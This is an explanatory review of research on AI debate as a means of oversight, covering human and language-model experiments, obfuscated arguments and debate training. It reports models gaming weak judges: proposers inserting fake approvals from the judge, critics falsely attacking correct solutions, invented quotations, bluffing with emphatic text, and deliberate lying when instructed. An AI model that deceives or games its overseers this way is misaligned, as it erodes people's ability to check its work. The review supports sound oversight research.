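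The location of the emeralds didn't settle the question, and the dishonest debater admitted that he had no direct evidence of a ransom plan. The judge still called the honest debater's error a "flat-out lie" and said that it alone was reason enough to vote against the honest side. Because honest debaters can misread a story, Michael and colleagues hadn't told judges to punish every falsehood, but judges usually voted against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This gives dishonest debaters a reason to look for small mistakes by their opponents, even irrelevant ones.

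Explaining a quotation away is riskier, because the explanation needs its own support from the text. In "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the question was why Starre could claim an asteroid as her own. The honest debater quoted her explanation that a small asteroid belongs to whoever is on it. The dishonest debater replied that Starre was lying to avoid an arranged marriage and that her grandfather had bought the asteroid for her. The judge asked for supporting quotes, the dishonest debater couldn't find any, and the honest debater won.

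### Can selective quoting become obfuscation?

In an obfuscated argument, neither side can find the flaw. Michael and colleagues write, "We don't observe obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in our setting." Their abstract uses "obfuscating" in a different sense when it attributes 52 per cent of the errors in human consultancy to "debaters obfuscating the relevant evidence from the judge". In those 13 sessions, consultants kept key evidence from the judge. The consultant could read that evidence, and an honest debater could have read it too if there had been one.

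Finding the flaw in an argument about a 5,000-word story is rarely hard, because both debaters can read the whole text in well under an hour. The refutation may be a few words away, as in "Stalemate in Space", or may require several passages, as in "The Cool War". When Michael and colleagues say that an honest debater left out important evidence, they mean evidence they could identify in the story afterwards. That debater needed more care or skill, and perhaps more space, but the search was feasible.

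But some true answers have no counter-quote because they depend on something being absent from the text. In one consultancy, the question was about the highest position held by any woman on a planet called Flamme. The right answer was "servant" and the wrong one "farmer". The honest consultant quoted passages about female servants and said that the story never mentioned women farming, but no quotation could prove this. The consultant offered to paste in the whole story, then realised it was far too long. The judge gave the right answer a probability of 98 per cent but worried that "key ev could have been left out".

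A second debater largely solves this problem. If the story mentioned a woman farmer, the debater arguing for "farmer" would quote the passage, so the lack of a quote is good evidence that no such passage exists. This inference depends on the debater being able to search the whole text. It would be much weaker for an archive of ten million pages, where both debaters could miss a relevant document. Selective quoting could then come much closer to obfuscation. The honest debater might have good independent reasons to reject a conclusion but be unable to find the document in the archive that would expose the error in the argument for it. The dishonest debater wouldn't be hiding the document, because he wouldn't know where it was either.

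Questions about a whole story cause a different problem. Suppose a character is generous in 40 small scenes and selfish in three, and the question is what she is like. The dishonest debater quotes the three selfish scenes. The honest debater knows that they are unrepresentative but can quote only a few of the 40 generous ones, so the judge may see two equally good sets of quotations. This isn't an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater knows exactly what evidence the judge is missing. A larger quotation allowance or a trusted count of the scenes would help.

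The hardest case is knowledge that a debater can't trace to particular passages. Michael and colleagues note that their debates could succeed by revealing only a small part of each story, and that this may not work for knowledge of complex patterns learned from many examples. Someone who has read thousands of an author's letters might recognise a sentence as ironic without remembering which letters she learned this from. If her opponent quotes the sentence as sincere, she may be right to object but unable to show why. Debates about a single short story can't test this, since everything the debaters need to know is in the story.

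The study also provides limited evidence of what a determined liar could do. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily. The debaters could sometimes win with a well-chosen quotation when the judge was impatient, so they had little reason to build an argument that nobody could untangle.

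## How do prompted language models argue for wrong answers?

Researchers can tell a language model to defend any answer, and can repeat this thousands of times. Several experiments since 2024 have turned existing models into debaters by instructing them or picking the best of several drafts, without training them to win. When wrong answers won, it was usually for ordinary reasons: the honest side chose a poor quotation, a critic overlooked a bug, or the judge claimed to have checked something it hadn't.

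### Picking the most persuasive draft

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science fiction stories hidden from the judge, the same kind of stories that Michael and colleagues used. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, in turns of up to 150 words, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong answer. Software checked each quotation against the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

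A method called best-of-N made debaters more persuasive. The debater writes several drafts of its next argument, a second model estimates how likely each one is to win over a judge, and the highest-rated draft goes into the debate. Like the judge, the second model hasn't read the story. In one example, two drafts argue that a narrator doesn't admire a man called Gorb, whom he suspects of posing as an alien to get a job. The second model estimated that the debater had a 99.98 per cent chance of winning with one draft and a 95.4 per cent chance with the other.

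The table gives the judges' accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo argued and chose from 16 drafts.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Dishonest debaters therefore won 24 per cent of their debates in front of the model judge and 12 per cent in front of people.

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different drafting methods, to test whether persuasiveness helps the honest side more than the dishonest side. They gave each debater one Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a debater with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 76 per cent of the time. Debaters did better with right answers, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When copies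 of the same model debated each other, judges were also more accurate if the model was more persuasive.

In consultancy, by contrast, choosing from more drafts helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, so judges became less accurate. The researchers suggest that fine-tuned models are already good at defending the truth, which leaves more room to improve their lies. The same improvement may do less damage in a debate, where an opponent can quote the story in reply. Persuading a judge when no one argues the other side is therefore weak evidence that a false claim would survive an informed opponent.

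This result is encouraging for debate, but it depends on the quotations. When the researchers removed them, leaving only the arguments, accuracy fell because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. Judges did best with quotations alone. Letting debaters add any prose of their own helped the dishonest side on balance, even when both sides could write the same amount. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker when a model other than the judge chose the drafts.

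### What happened when people chose the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and the judges' explanations for all 161 wrong verdicts among the 953 that people gave in the main test. A verdict could have several causes. The main ones in debates were:

| What went wrong | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| Honest debater chose poor quotations | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent properly | 26% |
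| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 14% |
| Debate was hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 9% |

The story often contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the honest debater either didn't use it or repeated an earlier quotation instead. In consultancy, 74 per cent of the wrong verdicts involved a judge who couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence.

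The dishonest consultants relied on selective quoting, as the human ones had. Invented quotations came mostly from weaker debaters and were a poor tactic because the software could expose them. Stronger debaters preferred longer, genuine quotations.

### Debaters who gave up

Some dishonest debaters lost because they conceded. Khan and colleagues found this a particular problem on exam-style questions such as those in MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. A model that couldn't argue convincingly for a wrong answer would often concede or admit to an error it had slipped into its own solution. The researchers think this happens because fine-tuning encourages honesty, and they couldn't stop it by rewording the prompt.

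Concessions make debate look better than it is. If the dishonest side concedes every time, the judge is always right, but the experiment hasn't tested whether anyone can refute a lie. Rewording even a small part of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on an extra 3 per cent of questions, so the researchers gave both debaters the same instructions and didn't tell either that its answer was wrong. They also preferred questions about stories, because a long story usually contains something a dishonest debater can quote.

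A model that points out its own planted error knows where the error is, so its argument isn't obfuscated. An experiment full of such debaters is unlikely to produce obfuscated arguments.

### Does it matter what the model believes?

A debater assigned a wrong answer may argue worse because it doesn't believe what it is saying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each of 300 questions five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently when the wording changed.

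Before a debate, a model read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, and then chose a side. For example, a model that put duty before revenge was told that the judge was vindictive and inclined to support vigilante justice. Models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't have the personality described, and the researchers told it to be objective.

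Models won more often when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that went against the model's beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues take the higher win rate as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' moral views and was easier to convince when they argued for those views. GPT-5-chat's ratings fit this explanation, since the arguments it rated as better won less often.

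If models argue better for answers they believe, experiments that assign sides may underestimate how well a model would argue for a wrong answer it believes, although a sincere mistake isn't an obfuscated argument.

The study also found a large advantage for whoever spoke second in each round. That debater can attack an argument its opponent has just made, and nobody can answer its last statement. If experimenters don't balance the order, a dishonest debater may win just by speaking last.

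### When the judge can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that involve images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But Carro and colleagues (2026) note that debate without hidden information didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. These comparisons measure how often the judge was right, so they don't show what the models said when they argued successfully for wrong answers.

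Khan and colleagues had similar trouble in early tests. GPT-4 debaters didn't help Claude 2 answer MMLU questions, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model. On the GPQA science questions, the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The proposer and critic were copies of a stronger model, neither was assigned a side, and a weaker model judged.

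*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three sets of results in mathematics and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones. Debate raised balanced accuracy over consultancy by 13 to 14 points for three pairs of models on code and puzzles, and by about 6 points for two pairs in mathematics. The other three combinations of models and task showed no clear gain.

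Combining the figures that Elasky and colleagues published for critics and judges shows how often each kind of error occurred in full debates. Each pair below lists the debater first.

| Models | Task | Wrong solutions the critic endorsed | Wrong solutions the judge accepted | Correct solutions the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 22% | 22% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 51% | 47% | 1% |
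| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 27% | 33% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 37% | 43% | 12% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, but even there the critic endorsed between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions, so the judge often received no argument against them. Many of these dishonest wins happened because the critic failed to detect that the solution was wrong. But the larger Qwen judge accepted 33 per cent of the wrong solutions although its critic endorsed only 27 per cent, so at least 6 per cent won despite an objection.

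Critics usually went wrong by accepting the proposer's description of the problem. Judges did the same in consultancy. In one puzzle, a consultant said that the answer consisted of four copies of the input, some of them flipped. The judge checked the proposed grid against this description and accepted it because it matched. One of the examples in the puzzle contradicted the description, and 165 cells of the grid were wrong.

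Judges could do worse with an unopposed explanation than with no explanation. In mathematics, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.64 on macro-F1, another measure that gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions, when it read only the solution. The score fell to 0.54 when the proposer also argued for the solution, but was 0.69 with a full debate. Elasky and colleagues found that the extra explanations led judges to agree with wrong solutions.

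### Invented checks

The published transcripts include several cases in which somebody claimed to have tested a program but got the test wrong.

In the problem "Blocked Points", the correct output for an input of zero was 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The honest critic pointed out that the program failed for zero, although it wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of test results in which the program printed 1, explained this by a special rule for zero that wasn't in the program, and accepted the solution with 99 per cent confidence. It could have confirmed the flaw by following a few lines of code.

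Critics also made false attacks. In "The Tournament", a critic worked through a correct program by hand but skipped a line that lowers a counter after each step, so it concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the faulty calculation. Critics rejected correct solutions much more often in code than in puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of how a program runs is easier to make plausible than a false rule for a puzzle. A judge that doesn't run the program may believe the false account.

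Sometimes the judge made a mistake without being misled by a debater. In a problem called "Two Teams", both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge invented a bug and rejected it. The line above the supposed bug prevented the problem the judge described. The judge had instructions to construct its own test, and the researchers suspect that this encouraged the fabrication.

The critic's presence could also make a judge less careful. When gpt-oss-20B reached the correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates. The judges that benefited from debate checked far more often, according to Claude Opus, which labelled the transcripts. The researchers didn't compare its labels with human ones.

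The better judges also seem to have relied on the critic more than this suggests. In the programming debates, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic may have been wrong mainly on harder problems, which would explain some of the difference. Still, Elasky and colleagues describe much of the judges' behaviour as "rubber stamping". A dishonest critic may not need a sophisticated argument if the judge tends to adopt its verdict.

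A few apparent wins for dishonest debaters came from faulty answer keys. The team abandoned BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, as a test for debate after finding problems in 57 per cent of its tasks. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the official test required nine. A debater who defended the ten-day answer was following the instructions, and a judge who agreed would have been marked wrong.

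One commenter objected that this format is closer to "a scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial and said they want to test both versions in training. We can learn more from the experiments about how models miss errors and defend their own mistakes than about how a model would try to win with an answer it knew was wrong.

### Debates about unfamiliar facts

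In 2026, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words, with one copy assigned to defend the false claim. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s was limited to exploratory research on them, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

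The researchers made the dishonest debater argue consistently from the false general belief, because otherwise the two debaters might have ended up defending the same position in different words. This rule kept the debates clear, but it also stopped the dishonest debater from using ambiguity, one of the tactics that had worked in the physics debates.

Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference. The dishonest side still won about 42 per cent of the debates, far more than the 12 per cent in the human test by Khan and colleagues. The judges' false beliefs probably explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the debaters had no hidden text from which to show the judge verified quotations. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent an account in which its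 answer was right.

A dishonest debater's chances depended on which model was judging. When the researchers didn't give the judges a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although this drop wasn't statistically significant.

In some experiments, several judges discussed the debate before deciding. When the judges were copies of the same model or otherwise similar, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In more diverse groups, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. This suggests that a wrong answer can spread through a jury, but the finding is about the judges' discussion, not the debaters' arguments.

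### Why the lack of obfuscated arguments is weak evidence

Neither Khan and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues included obfuscated arguments among the errors they classified. The closest category is Khan's "difficult to demonstrate via quotes", but in those cases the honest debater can read the evidence and only lacks a short way to show it. The experiments mostly didn't give models a good opportunity to produce obfuscated arguments, so their absence isn't reassuring.

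The debates were short, with turns of 100 to 200 words that left little room for an argument with hundreds of steps. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates also had short turns, but recursion allowed the whole argument to be much larger than the part the judge saw. The model debates didn't use recursion. For the three pairs of models that debate helped on code and puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94 to 99 per cent of the time, so what followed the critic's first statement rarely changed the outcome.

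The tasks also made errors fairly easy to locate. An honest debater could search a short story for a contradictory passage or check a puzzle's rule against its examples. A bug in a program can be hard to find, but an honest critic can usually prove it exists with a single input that produces the wrong output, without understanding the rest of the program.

Nothing pushed the models to discover unusual strategies either. If a model wrote an obfuscated argument in one of every 1,000 drafts, a set of 16 drafts would have only about a 1.6 per cent chance of containing one, and the rating model would still have to prefer it. Training could make a rare successful strategy more common in later debates, but choosing among drafts can't, because it doesn't change the model. Models that concede when they can't defend an answer are even less likely to find such a strategy.

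Finally, few researchers looked for obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues asked whether judges and critics had done their own checking, copied the other side's assumptions or invented reasons, but not whether a critic knew that a solution was wrong and couldn't find the mistake. Their format could hide such cases because the critic could only agree or disagree. In the programming debates, the main instructions told the judge to reject a solution only if there was a specific input on which it failed. A critic that was sure a solution was wrong but couldn't produce such an input would probably lose if it disagreed, so it had a reason to agree. The transcript would then look as if the critic had been fooled.

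Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their experiments, because the theory assumes a different debate structure and particular limits on computing power. That is a good reason not to treat their results as a test of the theory. But the problem could still arise in practice, because a proposer could submit a long solution that a critic has good reason to reject but can't find an error in.

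In a stronger test, like the one suggested for the physics arguments, capable models and people could search honest and dishonest arguments of different lengths for flaws. The dishonest debater would get instructions for building obfuscated arguments, enough space to follow them and no training that makes it volunteer its mistakes. Critics could say "this is wrong, but I can't find where". If they kept finding the errors as the arguments grew longer, the absence of obfuscated arguments would be much more informative. Training the debaters to win would make the test stronger still.

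## What do language models learn when they are trained to win debates?

Researchers have trained language models to win debates since 2023, and this training makes the models more persuasive. In the first experiments, the models mainly learned to find better evidence in a hidden story. In later experiments with mathematics problems, models acting as critics also learned to attack correct solutions with false or empty objections.

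### Finding better quotations

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes how Radhakrishnan trained the language model Claude 2 to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Earlier models had struggled to respond to an opponent over several rounds, so each debater wrote one opening argument without seeing the other's. A judge model then chose an answer. Training rewarded the winning argument and penalized the losing one, by more when the judge's preference was stronger.

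Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on debates paired with the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, and these figures don't show one because they compare successive versions of the judge. When one debater was more skilled than the other, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side that debater argued.

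Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the debaters were learning to pick the best evidence for whichever answer they defended. For a debater defending the wrong answer, the best evidence is often a real but misleading passage, so training probably improved selective quoting as well as honest argument.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers at New York University trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, on the same kind of question. They had the model write two versions of a speech, played out the debate with each, and trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the answer the model was defending. The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on people's verdicts and then left unchanged.

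The fully trained model won 67 per cent of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31 per cent for the version that had only imitated earlier transcripts. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging the trained debaters, who quoted 96 per cent more words.

By contrast, consultants that the team trained without an opponent became more convincing without making the judge more accurate. They seemed to quote less, and 98 per cent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. When the researchers used GPT-4o as the judge instead, debaters that had done well with the original judge almost always did well again (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

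Refuting the other side contributed little to the debaters' success. Averaged over all stages of training, judges were right 77 per cent of the time in debates and 75 per cent in double consultancy, where neither side replies to the other. Judges were also as accurate in one-turn debates, where the debaters could not reply to each other, as in two-turn debates. So the honest side mostly won by having better evidence, and the experiment barely tested whether it could refute a complicated lie.

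Dishonest debaters won more often on questions that the model got wrong. Before training the model to win, the researchers asked it which answer it would rather defend. Dishonest debaters later won 34.3 per cent of the time on questions where it had chosen the wrong answer, compared with 17.5 per cent where it had chosen correctly. On the questions it got wrong, some honest debaters may not have known that they were right, which would rule out an obfuscated argument under the 2020 definition. The researchers caution that stronger models might still discover obfuscated arguments.

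### Why critics attack correct solutions

In both of these experiments, researchers assigned the answers, so training could only change how the model argued for them. Two experiments in 2026 instead let a proposer choose its own answer to a mathematics problem, while a critic tried to get it rejected. In each, one model learned both roles.

In experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the critic's reward increases with each vote the judge casts against the proposer, which gives the critic a weak incentive to be honest. A critic that confirms a correct solution can therefore expect little or no reward, whereas an invented objection may win a vote or two and carries no penalty if it fails.

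A critic that attacks every solution is the dishonest debater whenever the solution is correct. If the proposer is right three quarters of the time, the critic is dishonest in three quarters of debates, and that share grows as the proposer improves. Training a good proposer therefore gives the critic more practice at attacking correct solutions.

### Harsh criticism and a change of mind

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, as both proposer and critic. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B-A3B itself in the other.

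The researchers tried two kinds of debate. In the shorter one, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. In the longer one, the proposer could then reply, and the critic had another turn. They compared both with training a proposer with the same judge but no critic, and with training a proposer on the correct answers.

Proposers became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers, as the researchers had expected. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly when training began.

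In the longer debates with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

Transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to call nearly every solution incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotional language, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in the final turn, so the proposer had no objection to answer in its only reply.

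Proposers improved even while the judge was rejecting their correct answers because training compares several attempts at the same problem. A correct solution only has to receive more reward on average than a wrong one. Suppose the judge accepts 30 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive three times as much reward on average as wrong ones. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, all solutions would receive the same reward and the proposer could not learn from comparing them.

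The researchers were cautious about these results. The published figures came from a single random seed, meaning one run of each method, although other runs looked similar. The researchers had also spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than those for the method without a critic, and they hadn't tested each part of the set-up separately. The results are therefore weak evidence that debate is more accurate than the method without a critic. The evidence for the false attacks is stronger, since they appeared with both judges and are easy to see in the transcripts.

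The researchers blamed the rules of the debate more than the particular models. The critic could gain only by getting solutions rejected, and it always spoke last. They suggested penalizing critics for objections that the proposer could show were baseless, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They hadn't yet shown that either change would work, and they worried that blocking one tactic might lead to another.

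### Training with short critiques

Kenton and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with a stronger model. They trained a model of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The accuracy of the model in training started slightly below the judge's but soon surpassed it.

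The proposer and critic could reason privately for as long as they needed. The critic's visible reply was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost some reward for going over. The solution had no word limit. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was flawed.

The table shows the best accuracy that proposers reached on problems they hadn't trained on.

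| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. However, the improvement was only 2.1 percentage points, and it comes from combining four debate runs with different word limits and instructions. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, but if the problem is hard, all the attempts are likely to fail.

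The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy is highest, so a method that stays accurate as training continues is much more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

The judge also stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For example, a judge that accepts 51 of 60 correct solutions and 10 of 40 wrong ones scores 0.60. If false attacks raise the number of correct solutions it rejects from 9 to 30, its score falls to 0.25, even though it still catches as many wrong ones. A stable score is therefore some evidence that neither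 the proposer nor the critic was getting much better at exploiting the judge.

### How proposers cheated without a critic

Proposers trained without a critic learned to insert fake comments into their solutions in which the judge or an absent critic approved of the work. These appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions 30 per cent of the way through training, and later in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

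In one example, a boss delivers nine letters during the day, each time putting the new one on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary always types the top letter. At lunchtime, we know only that letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters?

The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be the next one typed. Each of the first seven letters might or might not still be in the pile, so the proposer answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some of the older letters before it arrives. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704.

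The proposer ended its solution with a long series of imaginary checks in which the judge and critic found everything in order, and the judge accepted the solution. A critic could have refuted it in one sentence by pointing out that letter 9 might already be finished.

### What critics learned

With a critic present, the fake endorsements disappeared, but proposers still relied on shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. The critics learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped and to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

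At the start of training, critics often agreed that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. Some were instructed to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest possible case against every solution. Training led to the same behaviour in both groups, so the reward evidently mattered more than the instructions.

Some of the attacks were good. In one example, the proposer had to minimise the product of two sums whose total was 8. It answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The proposer had found a lower bound for one of the sums and assumed that the sum could reach it. This error was quite subtle, but the critic explained within its 100-word limit why the sum couldn't reach that bound.

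In another example, the proposer correctly found the two values of *x* for which three expressions form a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero. The proposer had already said that the terms in that case, 0, 1 and 2/3, don't form a geometric sequence. The judge checked this and rejected the accusation.

The critic missed a better quibble. One of the proposer's two answers produces the sequence −2, 0, 0, and some definitions of a geometric sequence don't allow zeros. In other debates, similar complaints about ambiguity sometimes won a few of the judge's votes, but seldom a majority.

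### What happened without a word limit

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long answers. In a blog post about the work, they add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They now think that, by default, debate training teaches players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

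Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, and accuracy developed similarly with each. With the 150-word limit, however, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate.

The limit can also hurt an honest critic, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. It applies to the critique but not to the solution, so a dishonest proposer could write a very long argument that an honest critic has to answer in a short paragraph. This didn't cause obvious trouble with competition problems, whose solutions are fairly short, but it could be a serious disadvantage against an obfuscated argument, or even an ordinary long argument with several connected mistakes.

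Kenton and colleagues also matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. Critics seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training, and proposers after about 40 per cent. The researchers saw no clear cycles in which each side kept inventing new tactics to beat the other. That is good for stability, but it means the experiment may not show what critics would do if they kept improving.

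### Invented quotations and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to test less capable supervision. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself.

The critic now relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. It put these claims in bold or capital letters, and the judge often believed them. Its valid objections mostly concerned copying mistakes in the solution.

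A direct quotation sounds like strong evidence, but this judge had the whole solution and could have checked whether the words were there. Software checked quotations in the debates about hidden stories but not in these, and the judge was weak enough that inventing them was worthwhile. A simple text search would stop this trick, but it wouldn't catch a false claim about what the problem meant.

The researchers then gave the proposer a chance to reply. The weak judge was more reliable than it had been with a critique alone, and proposers became nearly as accurate as those trained with the normal judge and no reply. The weak judge's reliability still declined during training, at about the same rate as the normal judge's had, but from a lower starting point.

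In one of these debates, the proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations. The critic told the judge to look carefully at how the proposer had calculated a derivative, but didn't point to an error. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge agreed. Without that reply, the weak judge would have had to decide whether the critic's concern was justified.

Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped, even though neither side became more honest in tone. The critic still bluffed, and the proposer learned to answer with bold text, capital letters and accusations of its own. But the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, a reply did not help, presumably because that judge already handled most of the bluffs.

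### Does it help to tell a model to lie?

Kenton and colleagues also instructed some proposers to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. At first the proposers did so, but not very well. One revealed its purpose by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Another proposer had to find the smallest whole number whose square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, each rounded down, all differ from one another and from the number itself. The proposer found that every case it tried was impossible, then announced that the answer was 1,024. This is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2. The judge ruled against the proposer, but in its reasoning it miscalculated the eighth root and claimed that 1,024 was the known correct answer. Training with a judge this erratic gives a critic confusing feedback about which arguments work.

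Later in training, the proposers ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. At their peak, they were about as accurate as proposers that had never received it. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

Training didn't correct dishonest critics in the same way. When the judge was weak, critics told to mislead it kept claiming arithmetic errors and other flaws that didn't exist, and the judge kept believing them. The proposers still became more accurate, but the judge was less reliable than in ordinary debates. So debate training seems to discourage lying much more in proposals than in critiques. This fits the rewards, because critics gain by exposing a wrong proposal, but proposers may have no chance to answer a false critique before the judge decides.

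These tests provide little evidence about a model that has already learned to deceive people. The researchers call an instruction to lie a relatively mild stress test, and a model that stops following an instruction when doing so doesn't help it win might keep a learned goal for much longer.

### Why did the two experiments turn out differently?

Judges got worse during debate training in the Qwen experiment, but in the Gemini experiments debate protected them from getting worse. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

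| | Qwen experiment | Main Gemini experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the model's existing ability | More room for improvement |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens (word fragments) | Long reasoning allowed |
| Critique | Up to several hundred words | 50 to 150 words |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Evidence | One published run per method | Four debate runs, three without a critic |

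Kenton and colleagues emphasize the first two differences. They think the Qwen researchers had to restrict the model's reasoning because it could otherwise solve most of the problems. Easy problems are also bad for training critics. If nine out of ten solutions are correct, there are nine that a critic could falsely attack for every one with a real mistake to find.

The word limit may matter even more. When Kenton and colleagues left it out, their critics also dominated the judge, despite the better model and harder problems. Their results are therefore closer to those of the Qwen experiment than the headline findings suggest. But nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to the word limit, the problems or the judge.

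The Qwen researchers regard the critic's behaviour as a flaw in the rules that would probably appear with other models and tasks. Kenton and colleagues agree that it needs fixing but see their own results as a good sign for debate, because a fairly simple restriction kept the judge reliable long enough for the proposer to benefit.

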